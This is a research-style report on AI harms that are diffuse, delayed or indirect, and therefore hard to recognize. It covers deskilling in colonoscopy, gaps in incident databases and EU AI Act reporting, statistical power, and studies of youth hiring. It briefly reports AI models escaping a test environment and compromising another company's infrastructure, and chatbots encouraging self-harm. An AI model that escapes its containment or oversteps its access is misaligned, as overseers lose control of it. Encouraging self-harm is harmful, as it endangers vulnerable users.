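# Diffuse and delayed harms from AI that are hard to recognize

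## What the risk source is and why such harms escape notice

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) give nobody an obvious reason to complain because they are spread thinly across many people, appear years after their cause, or affect people who never used the system. By the time anyone recognizes them, they may be hard to undo. Colonoscopy may be an example. Doctors use this camera examination of the bowel to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics now use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations during the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% during the three months after.

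If the software caused that drop, then in about six of every hundred patients, doctors missed a growth that they would have found a few months earlier. Those patients would not know to complain, and the doctors would have no event to report. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that better detection lowers the later risk of bowel cancer and death. The harm would therefore appear years later, as some extra cancers among the many that occur anyway.

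It is uncertain whether the software caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues compared two short periods in one country without randomization, and a different mix of patients or seasonal variation could explain the difference. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians worried about fading skills, but such a general worry does not identify a particular patient, clinic or date.

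### The entry in the taxonomy

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) includes "Challenges in perceiving, measuring, and recognizing harm" in its list of risk sources, meaning factors that cause or contribute to harm. According to the paper, harm from AI often appears subtly or over the long term, which makes it hard to identify, measure and address. The paper takes the term "systemic risk" from the EU AI Act, where it means a large-scale risk to society or the economy from highly capable general-purpose AI, rather than the collapse of a connected system, as it does in finance.

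The group searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened these, checked 112 more closely and kept 86. From the 86 they identified 50 sources of risk and 13 categories of risk, including discrimination, concentration of power and irreversible change. This was a rapid review, in which the researchers noted risks and sources but left thorough coding for a later version. A significant portion of the documents had not been peer-reviewed. The taxonomy is meant to be descriptive, so Uuk and colleagues take no position on how plausible or important any item is. The entry's place on the list therefore shows that scholars have written about the problem, but it is not evidence of how often the problem occurs.

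European regulators have since concentrated on other risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes an argument during the drafting over whether to concentrate on such extreme risks or give others equal weight. Manipulation can work slowly, but a gradual loss of medical skill does not clearly fit any of the four categories.

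Three other entries in the taxonomy are similar to this one, and an investigator needs to know which obstacle they face. The colonoscopy case, with some details invented, shows how the entries differ.

| Entry | What stays unknown | In the colonoscopy case |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges in perceiving, measuring, and recognizing harm | Whether there is a harm, and how large it is | Nobody notices that doctors find fewer adenomas |
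| Complexity-induced knowledge gap | Whether the AI system caused it | Clinics see the drop but cannot show that the software produced it |
| Complex attribution and responsibility | Who should answer for it | The software's role is clear, but vendor, hospital and doctors blame one another |
| Unclear attribution from AI component interactions | Which part of the technology did it | The detection model, video processing and alert display interact, and engineers cannot isolate the fault |

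The entries in this group overlap. The description of the knowledge gap also mentions the difficulty of demonstrating harm, which is hard to separate from the difficulty of recognizing it. One reason may be that much of the group comes from a single paper. Of the 38 selected quotations about risk sources in Uuk and colleagues' appendix, 15 come from *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), an article on European law. The passages on proving harm, delay, interacting components and responsibility shared by many actors are all among them. Another quotation, from a paper on sociotechnical harms, repeats Smuha's phrase about the "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character" of a practice. Other papers among the 86 may also support these entries, since the appendix is only a selection. But the visible support is largely one conceptual argument, which has to be judged on its merits and not counted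 as independent support from 86 papers.

### How a harm to society goes unnoticed

Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three types by whose interest is set back. If a facial recognition system is biased against people of colour, a man whom the police stop because of a false match suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks to the people of colour who pass the cameras, even if they are strangers to one another. Societal harm is damage to an interest of society as a whole. The biased system causes this too, because everyone, whatever their skin colour and whether or not a camera ever scanned them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

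A sceptic might doubt that society has interests beyond those of its members, and describe the same loss as a tiny setback to each of several million people. This makes little difference to who notices the loss, because either way, most of the people who lose something never encountered the system and have nothing specific to complain about.

European law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful practices, but Smuha gives three reasons why the people who encounter them often do not. The first is the knowledge gap problem. The man in the example may never learn that a camera picked him out, and if he suspects it, he cannot see inside the system to prove it. The second is the threshold problem. He may know, but decide that ten lost minutes do not justify a lawsuit. The third is the egocentrism problem. People accept a practice for personal gain, and their consent then weakens the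 case of anyone who wants to object on their behalf. At an airport, for example, the man may have agreed to the scanning because it shortens the queue. The appendix in Uuk and colleagues quotes the first two problems but leaves out egocentrism, though it may matter a good deal for AI services that people take up willingly.

Societal harm tends to appear over the longer term, so anyone who complains has to connect a present condition to a practice that began years ago, often inside an opaque system. The harm is also intangible, since a weakening of the rule of law cannot be photographed like an oil spill and there is no agreed unit for measuring it. It can also build up from errors that are minor for society when taken one at a time. Thousands of false matches by police systems, across many cities and years, might make a society unequal, yet each police force could truthfully say that its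 own contribution was small.

Political theorists use the term "the problem of many hands" for a related difficulty, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one is clearly responsible for it. Smuha finds this problem at three levels. Within the AI system, components from different makers interact, and it may be unclear which one did the damage. Within the organization, one official buys the system, another sets the threshold for a match and a third stops the person it flags. Across the network of organizations that use such systems, the harm may have no single cause.

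*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) argues that dividing work among many people scatters the knowledge needed to recognize a harm, as well as the responsibility for it. In one example, a data engineer working on an insurance pricing system adds a step that converts addresses into map locations, which carries the demographic make-up of each neighbourhood into the risk scores. The engineer considers this a routine improvement to the data, and the colleagues who would recognize it as a fairness problem do not know that the step exists. If the engineer does raise a concern, managers may discount it as an ethical opinion from a technical employee. The account is theoretical and the insurance case is an illustration, but there is some empirical work behind it. Widder and Nafus (2023), whom Gogoll cites, found that modular software encourages engineers to push responsibility up or down the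 supply chain.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a conversational assistant, whereas a gradual shift in a user's confidence or reliance leaves no comparable record. The cause is also hard to establish. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both may be true.

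Li and colleagues caution that low visibility does not show whether a harm exists. Anyone who alleges a harm has to name an adverse outcome and produce evidence that ties it to the use of AI. Without this requirement, the idea of hard-to-recognize harms would be irrefutable, because every failure to find a harm would count as proof that it was well hidden.

### Diffuse, delayed and indirect harm

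The taxonomy's entry describes harm that is subtle or long-term. This wording conflates several properties that an investigator has to search for in different ways.

A diffuse harm spreads over so many people that each one's share is small or looks like chance. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalizes the residents of certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only one ordinary refusal. Nobody has the resources to sue, no journalist reports on it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Comparing refusal rates between postcodes might reveal it, but interviewing the applicants one at a time probably would not.

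A delayed harm appears long after the practice that caused it began. One example is the cancers that could follow from missed adenomas. A clinic that kept no record of its adenoma detection rate before it adopted the software would have little to compare against when the cancers appeared.

An indirect harm reaches people through intermediate steps, and often they never used the system. In Smuha's example, a campaign analyses personal data and targets some voters with manipulative messages. If this changes the result of an election, the new government also rules over people who saw no message and shared no data. A study of the targeted voters would miss most of those affected.

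These properties can coincide, and *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical case. A person who hands a writing task to an AI system saves effort now. The text goes into encyclopedias, news sites and scientific papers, which developers use to train later models. Models that learn from earlier models' output can lose accuracy and variety, so the harm comes later and indirectly, and it falls on everyone who relies on those models or on the shared stock of knowledge. Each writer's contribution is negligible. Such harms seldom produce the separate events that incident databases collect, a limitation that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) acknowledges in its own set of 1,331 child-related cases.

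### Why late recognition can be costly

Entrenchment occurs when people rely on a practice so widely that reversing it is very difficult. A harm can then become harder to reverse while people fail to notice it, although the entry's wording does not include this idea. The usual reference is the British scholar David Collingridge, who described a dilemma in 1980. Society can steer a technology most easily in its early stages, when people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify steering it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

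A clinic that has just installed detection software can switch it off. After ten years, it might have trained its younger doctors with the software always on and scheduled appointments around how fast they work with it. Switching it off would then leave patients with doctors who had never learned to work without it. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. According to Genus and Stirling, this cost tends to be high for technologies with long lead times, heavy capital investment and specialized infrastructure.

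Experts can further delay recognition of a harm. In the 1930s, Kehoe dominated research on lead in the environment, and his findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Fast adoption also leaves less time for scrutiny. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) cites evidence that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the commercial internet did, and warns that systems may become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly.

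*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) observes that Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency, and that Collingridge thought it could be overcome. He advised keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover and correct quickly. The record since then is mixed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Control lagged but generally caught up where regulators already understood how the harm worked. For example, millions of polluting cars went on the road before anyone reduced their emissions. Regulators had more difficulty where the mechanism was new, or where the damage depended on how people changed their behaviour around a technology. Lost skill in colonoscopy would be one of these harder cases, because it would come from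 doctors adapting to the software.

### Whether failing to notice a harm can be a cause of it

It is fair to object that the difficulty of recognizing a harm is not itself a source of risk. In a clinic, for example, the software and the habits it encourages would do the damage, and the failure to notice would be a fact about the observers, just as a leaking roof rots the beams whether or not anybody looks in the attic. Listing that failure beside items such as weaponization capabilities seems to confuse ignorance of a harm with its cause.

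The complaint is right about how these harms begin but less convincing about how large they become. How much a leaking roof rots depends on when the owner finds the leak and mends it. Suppose a practice does one unit of damage in its first year and the damage doubles each year as use spreads. If people detect the harm and stop the practice after two years, the total is three units, but if they take five years, it is 31. Entrenchment would widen the gap, because the later people start trying to stop a practice, the longer it takes. Uuk and colleagues count contributing factors as sources of risk, and late detection can be one because it removes the correction that would have limited the harm.

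The environmental cases give this reply some support. Photochemical smog in Los Angeles and the loss of stratospheric ozone both reached the policy agenda quickly once scientists had identified the mechanism, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, although controlling them took longer and caused more conflict. With climate change, however, scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and had confirmed that it could matter on a large scale two to three decades before governments took it up. That knowledge did not lead to correction, in part because material interests opposed it. Late detection therefore makes a harm worse only if someone would have acted on an earlier warning, and we can't assume that anyone would for an AI practice that already has the support of firms and satisfied users.

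## Checking what incident reports can and cannot show

People looking for early warnings will probably start with public records of AI incidents. A harm generally enters these records only if there is an identifiable event, the harm is large enough to count, somebody connects it to an AI system, and somebody has a reason to report it. How strict each condition is depends on who keeps the record.

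### Four definitions of an incident

Researchers often use three public collections of incident reports. People submit and review the cases in two of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. The third, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses language models to sort news stories. The EU AI Act adds a legal category, the "serious incident", which companies must report to the authorities.

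*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AIAAIC definition of an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives the AIID and OECD definitions, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the legal definition.

| Record | What has to happen | Which harms count | Where reports come from |
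|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An "alleged harm or near harm event" | Harm to people, property or the environment | Contributors, who mostly submit news articles |
| AIAAIC | A "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public | Disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Submissions that people review by hand |
| OECD monitor | An "event, circumstance or series of events" | Direct or indirect harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Clusters of news articles |
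| EU AI Act | An "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The company that provides the system |

The AIAAIC wording is the least suited to slow harms because it describes incidents as sudden. The OECD wording is the broadest, and "series of events" could cover a lender's model that wrongly refuses people loans month after month. But the OECD monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may list articles published further apart as separate events. News outlets would normally have to report a pattern that took years to develop as a pattern before the monitor could record it as one.

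The AI Incident Database (AIID) gets most of its submissions from a small group of readers. According to the classification framework, 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, mostly after coming across an article in their ordinary reading.

### What companies must report under the AI Act

The legal definition can include indirect harm. One of the European Commission's examples is software that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The definition can also include some diffuse harm. Under the draft guidance, only large-scale interference with fundamental rights should be reportable, and one example is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. The postcode case from the previous section could therefore qualify.

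Someone has to notice a harm before it can be reported. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual 15-day limit runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so the deadline doesn't start if nobody has seen the pattern of harm.

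The draft guidance also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. If the colonoscopy software kept marking suspicious spots as designed, there would be no such deviation, because the change was in how doctors performed without it. For medical devices, the Act in any case limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights. EU medical-device law has its own definition of an incident, which includes "any undesirable side-effect". Lost skill could arguably count as one, though this stretches the term and a clinic would still have to detect the loss.

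It is unclear how many systems the reporting duty covers yet. The published text of Article 73 gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a package of amendments entered into force a few days earlier, on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the package postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is not in the postponed sections, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are postponed. The duty may therefore have formally begun with few or no systems to apply to.

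Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Even dramatic events may not be covered. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Outsiders may also learn little from the reports because, according to the classification framework, there is no mandate for the authorities to combine them or share them publicly.

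### An illustration: two harms from one tool

Suppose a law firm gives its lawyers an AI research assistant. One lawyer files a brief citing a case that the assistant invented. Over five years, the firm's lawyers also become worse at finding and interpreting cases on their own. This second harm is assumed for the example.

The invented citation passes all four tests for a public database. The filing has a date, and the court and the other side have wasted time on it. Citing a case that does not exist strongly suggests the use of an AI system, and the lawyer may admit to having used one. The opposing lawyers gain by exposing the mistake, and the judge may describe it in a public ruling that a journalist can report. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), mentions a real British case in which a barrister's filings contained fabricated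 citations.

The same mistake would probably not be a serious incident under Article 73. A research tool sold to law firms is not obviously used in a high-risk field such as recruitment, credit or decisions by public authorities, and one false citation is not a large-scale interference with rights.

A lawyer's loss of skill fails the first test for the AIID and AIAAIC because there is no event. It might pass the OECD's first test, which includes the word "circumstance", but it may fail the second. The OECD's list of harms includes injuries, violations of rights and harm to communities, and a lawyer becoming less capable doesn't obviously fit, at least until a client suffers for it. If the assistant is reliable and always available, perhaps no client ever will, and it would then be right to leave the case out of the record.

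If clients suffer, the third and fourth tests still apply. The lawyers' skills might have declined because the firm cut its training budget rather than because of AI. The lawyers also have little reason to disclose the decline. Smuha's knowledge gap and threshold problems apply to the clients, who cannot see what a more skilled lawyer would have found and may lose too little to complain.

### What two large collections of incidents contain

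Li and colleagues combined the AIID and AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because it collects cases automatically and defines incidents more broadly. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. Two researchers practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Where a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst plausible case. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

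Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40% of the total, and many of these involved deepfakes. Resource demands, meaning the physical and human toll of building and running the systems, contributed to three. These counts don't show how much damage each does, because a deepfake fraud with a victim and a date is easier to record as an incident than a data centre's continuous use of electricity.

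The paper warns that harms that build up without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in these databases. Its examples include the loss of critical thinking, which researchers can measure only over months or years. The coders deliberately did not guess at such effects. If an image generator copied an artist's work, they coded the copyright violation but not a possible decline in the value of human artists.

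This omission could affect one of the paper's main findings, that most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Li and colleagues note that some cumulative harms, including weaker critical thinking and psychological addiction, may mostly affect users. A fuller record might therefore show users bearing a larger share of the harm.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the October 2026 study of 1,331 child-related incidents, reports a similar bias. Its most common specific harm to individual children was sexualization, with 316 cases, compared with 79 of addiction or compulsive use. The researchers caution against using these counts to rank the harms by importance, because dependency and subtle persuasion build up in private. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of the incidents. Its broad definition of "incident" did not remove the bias, because news coverage still determined which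 incidents it recorded, and the study accepted only discrete events or episodes.

A collection of incident reports can include a slow harm if it ends in an acute one. The study includes a 14-year-old who formed a relationship with a companion chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers coded the harm to the child as loss of life and recorded the child's dependence on the chatbot only under the type of failure. A child who became equally dependent but had no visible crisis would probably not appear in the collection.

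### How to interpret a low count

The classification framework describes six steps by which a harm gets into a database, with losses compounding from step to step. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, make a record that survives, and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the record, and the case has to fit the database's definition.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. If a deepfake fraud has an 80% chance of passing each step, 1,000 frauds would produce about 260 database entries. If a slow harm has a 10% chance at each step, a million cases would produce about one. But a single entry could also come from a rare harm that happened to attract attention, and a harm that did not exist would produce no entries. A low count is evidence that a harm is rare only to the extent that a common harm would have produced a high count. This is plausible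 for invented citations, which opposing lawyers and judges have reason to look for, but not for declining research skill.

Rising counts can mislead as well. The framework's main case study covers conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI system encouraged or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using company figures and other usage data, the researchers estimated that such failures rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought this support tripled from about 4 million to 12 million. The estimated failure rate therefore fell from 60% to 33% while the number of database entries rose sixfold. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's systems, and a poor response is not the same as an injury. But they show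 that the number of entries is a bad guide to both the scale of a problem and the risk in each use.

### Whether EU rules miss lawful harms

Better reporting would not solve the problem when the practice behind a harm is legal and works as intended. Kommerskollegium argues that EU law has a gap here. A million algorithmic recommendations that push a population towards the same behaviour might do harm, even though a single one does not. Each company's design decisions can be lawful while their combined effect changes how people get information, judge it and act on it. EU law mostly covers illegal content, defective products and identifiable injuries to individuals. The Digital Services Act does require very large platforms to assess risks to society, including risks to elections, but according to Kommerskollegium it sets no enforceable threshold for gradual damage from lawful content.

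The AI Act requires companies to report a "widespread infringement" within two days, and the European Commission lists public health and the functioning of democratic institutions among the collective interests that such an infringement can harm. But a lawful practice with a slow effect would not count, because the definition requires an act or omission contrary to EU law. The draft guidance adds that the infringement must also qualify as a serious incident.

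The Swedish argument is weaker for general-purpose models. Kommerskollegium says in a footnote that the duties on their providers do not address behavioural influence on users, but the code of practice names harmful manipulation as one of its four specified systemic risks. In the Act's preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 110* describes systemic risks more broadly. They include foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes, and they increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The list is explicitly open-ended, so a provider could treat a widespread loss of skill as a systemic risk.

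A provider might still not find such a loss. The code requires providers to collect and analyse data after release but, according to the classification framework, specifies no method for the analysis. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. Someone at the company must therefore monitor these risks, but may have no instruction to test whether users are losing skills. These duties do not cover a recommender system that is not such a model, or the combined effect of many companies' products. Kommerskollegium seems right that incident reporting misses lawful cumulative harms, but it understates what the Act requires the largest model providers to consider.

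The analysis also offers limited evidence that such harms are occurring. It cites large field experiments in which algorithms changed people's behaviour, but these experiments do not show that the influence accumulates into damage. It acknowledges that the effects of this influence on trade remain hard to measure.

### What incident records are still good for

Some of these gaps result from choices that record keepers could change. The OECD already counts a series of events as an incident, and it lists "hazards", cases that could plausibly lead to harm, separately. At the time of the classification framework's analysis, the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents. Broader definitions bring in more material, but also more repetition. The framework's search of the monitor for the self-harm question returned 77 matches for 2025. Removing duplicates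 and general articles about the trend left three individual cases.

According to the framework, however, so much goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This claim is fair for cleaned data but less safe for raw counts, which include duplicates and, in the AIID, alleged and near harms. For a harm that never produces an event, the lower bound is close to zero, which is correct but almost useless to an investigator. The researchers recommend using surveys and company data to study harms that are too diffuse or private for anyone to report.

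A cluster of incidents may be more useful than the total number. The draft guidance lists early detection of harmful patterns as a purpose of mandatory reporting, and separate events have sometimes made a gradual build-up visible. For example, Li and colleagues describe several magazines that received so many poor AI-generated submissions that their editors closed the online portals. No single submission did much damage, but each closure was an event that could be reported.

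A run of court filings with invented citations might be an early sign that lawyers are losing the habit of checking their sources. It might also mean that more lawyers use AI, or that more journalists are looking for mistakes. An investigator could separate these explanations by comparing the number of false citations per thousand AI-assisted filings with how often the tools invent cases. If the tools invent fewer cases but the rate in filings stays the same, lawyers are probably checking less. Incident databases contain neither figure, so the investigator would need data from courts, law firms and tests of the tools.

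## Measuring a slow harm across a population

When a harm produces no incidents, an investigator can still look for it by comparing how often a bad outcome occurs among people who are more and less exposed to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of adults are severely lonely and that regular use of AI assistants raises this to 10.5%. Among 100 million regular users, 10.5 million would be severely lonely, 500,000 of them because of AI. That is only about one case in 21, and nobody could identify those cases by interviewing the users.

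### Setting up the comparison

Investigators should start by naming the interest at stake and the people who hold it. "AI damages social life" is too vague, because almost any change could seem to confirm it, while "adults' close relationships" is narrower. If investigators can't describe a result that would count against their suspicion, they haven't defined the interest well enough.

Investigators then need an indicator, such as a standard loneliness questionnaire repeated every year. Hours spent alone would be a worse choice because some people enjoy being alone. An indicator may be bad if a second measure of the same interest moves the other way. Investigators should also choose the indicator before they see the results. If AI affects none of 20 independent indicators, testing them all at the usual 5% significance level still gives a 64% chance that at least one will seem to show an effect.

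The baseline has to come from before people adopted the technology, and preferably cover several years. Loneliness may have been unusually high during the lockdowns of 2020, so a study that started then might find that it fell as assistants spread. A longer series would show whether 2020 was unusual. Asking people afterwards how lonely they used to be is a poor substitute, since their present mood may affect their answers.

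The next step is to find a comparison group of similar people who use AI less. The main danger is that people choose whether to use AI, and lonely people may be more likely to do so. If they are, future users would be lonelier than non-users before any of them started. A better comparison uses differences in access that people did not choose, such as those created when an employer gives an assistant to some offices a year before others.

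### How many people a study needs

The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

p₁ is the rate without AI (0.10) and p₂ is the rate with it (0.105). The first z is 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if there is no difference. The second is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). Each group therefore needs about 58,000 people.

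A study with 5,000 people per group would miss the effect about 87% of the time. Its margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be compatible with both no harm and 500,000 extra cases.

The study also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. A year or two might be enough for loneliness, but cancers that follow from missed adenomas could take much longer. If the gap is still growing when the study ends, the follow-up was probably too short. Dropouts can also hide a harm, especially if the loneliest users stop answering the questionnaire.

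The calculation assumes that nobody in the comparison group uses AI. As more of that group adopts it, the difference between the two groups shrinks, even though the harm to each user stays the same. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

| Share of comparison group using AI | Difference between groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 points | 58,000 |
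| 50% | 0.25 points | 234,000 |
| 80% | 0.1 points | 1.47 million |
| 100% | None | No number is enough |

Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, partly because firms' adoption remains modest. Both can be true if many firms use AI only lightly. But this makes harm hard to measure, because the effects may be too small to detect while many people are still unexposed, and by the time they are large there may be no unexposed group left for comparison.

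Researchers can then compare heavy users with light users, or ask some people to stop using AI for a while. Neither fully replaces an unexposed group. A month without AI might not restore friendships that faded over five years, and non-users may be lonelier if their friends spend their evenings talking to a chatbot.

### Testing rival causes and deciding when to act

A large sample does not protect against a misleading comparison. Suppose severe loneliness affects 20% of people over 60 and 7.5% of younger people. A group in which 20% are over 60 will have an overall rate of 10%, and one in which 24% are over 60 will have a rate of 10.5%. This small difference in age would produce the whole apparent effect of AI, even in a study of millions.

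Investigators can adjust for age, but they also need to look for causes they have not measured. They can do this by checking a group or an outcome that AI should not affect. If people who rarely use assistants became lonelier at the same time and by the same amount as frequent users, something else was probably responsible.

Finally, the investigators and those who can act on their findings should agree in advance on what result would prompt action. A regulator might announce that companies will have to test changes to their assistants if the best estimate exceeds 0.3 points in two consecutive years and the margin of error excludes zero. Without such a rule, companies can ask for another study whenever the results are bad, and critics can dismiss any result that is reassuring.

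### Young workers' jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, applied much of this procedure to employment in the United States. They used payroll records from the company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks were to automation by language models, and used November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, as the baseline.

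By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, which counts against explanations that would affect everyone in an occupation. The gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers rather than from more young workers leaving.

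The estimated harm depends heavily on the baseline. In a longer series, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. A study with a mid-2020 baseline would have counted the end of a pandemic boom as part of the harm. By November 2022, the most exposed occupations were roughly back at their earlier relative position, so most of the fall after that date cannot be a return to normal.

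Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the AI diagnosis is flawed. One rival explanation is the rise in US interest rates that began in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

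Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation made more difference, cutting the gap to 9.1 points. If the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, or demand for graduates fell for some reason other than AI, the smaller figure is better. But if AI is especially good at what people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

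The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, whose margin of error included zero. The two datasets matched closely for professional, information and financial services. Most of the discrepancy came from education, health and public administration, where changes in the survey's weighting may have contributed. Some jobs may also have moved to firms outside the payroll sample.

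France's central bank published a similar comparison in October 2026. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment at firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed from November 2022 to March 2026. Endings of permanent contracts in this age group also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

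A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This points to a broader cause, although AI could still have added to the fall in some occupations. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* also reports little evidence of a large effect, but some signs that jobs are harder to find in the most exposed occupations.

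These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. In an occupation with 1,000 young workers, firms might normally hire 200 a year while 200 leave. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, the occupation has a net loss of only ten workers a year. The drop in hiring is bad for someone looking for a first job, but the number of workers hardly changes.

Total employment is an even less sensitive indicator. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the US sample, so a 19% shortfall among them would reduce the total by less than 2%. The wider French age band might also dilute an effect on the youngest workers, because the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 4.8 points among Americans aged 26 to 30. Countries also differ in how much AI their firms use, and Banque de France (2026) found signs that these differences are widening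 within the euro area.

Hiring of young people has probably weakened more in exposed occupations than in others in the United States and France. How much of this is due to AI remains uncertain, and the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole US economy. Earlier versions of the American study had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method, which adjusted for events at individual firms, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the 19%. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

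### Doctors' skills

The evidence on skill loss is thinner. The Polish colonoscopy study (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) had a clear indicator, the detection rate, and a baseline from before the software arrived. It compared 795 unassisted examinations from that earlier period with 648 from afterwards. The rate fell by six points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

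By the formula above, detecting a fall of that size takes about 820 examinations in each period, so the study was nearly large enough. Detecting a fall of one point would take more than 31,000 in each period. Both figures are minimums, because each of the 19 doctors performed many examinations and results from one doctor's patients are not fully independent.

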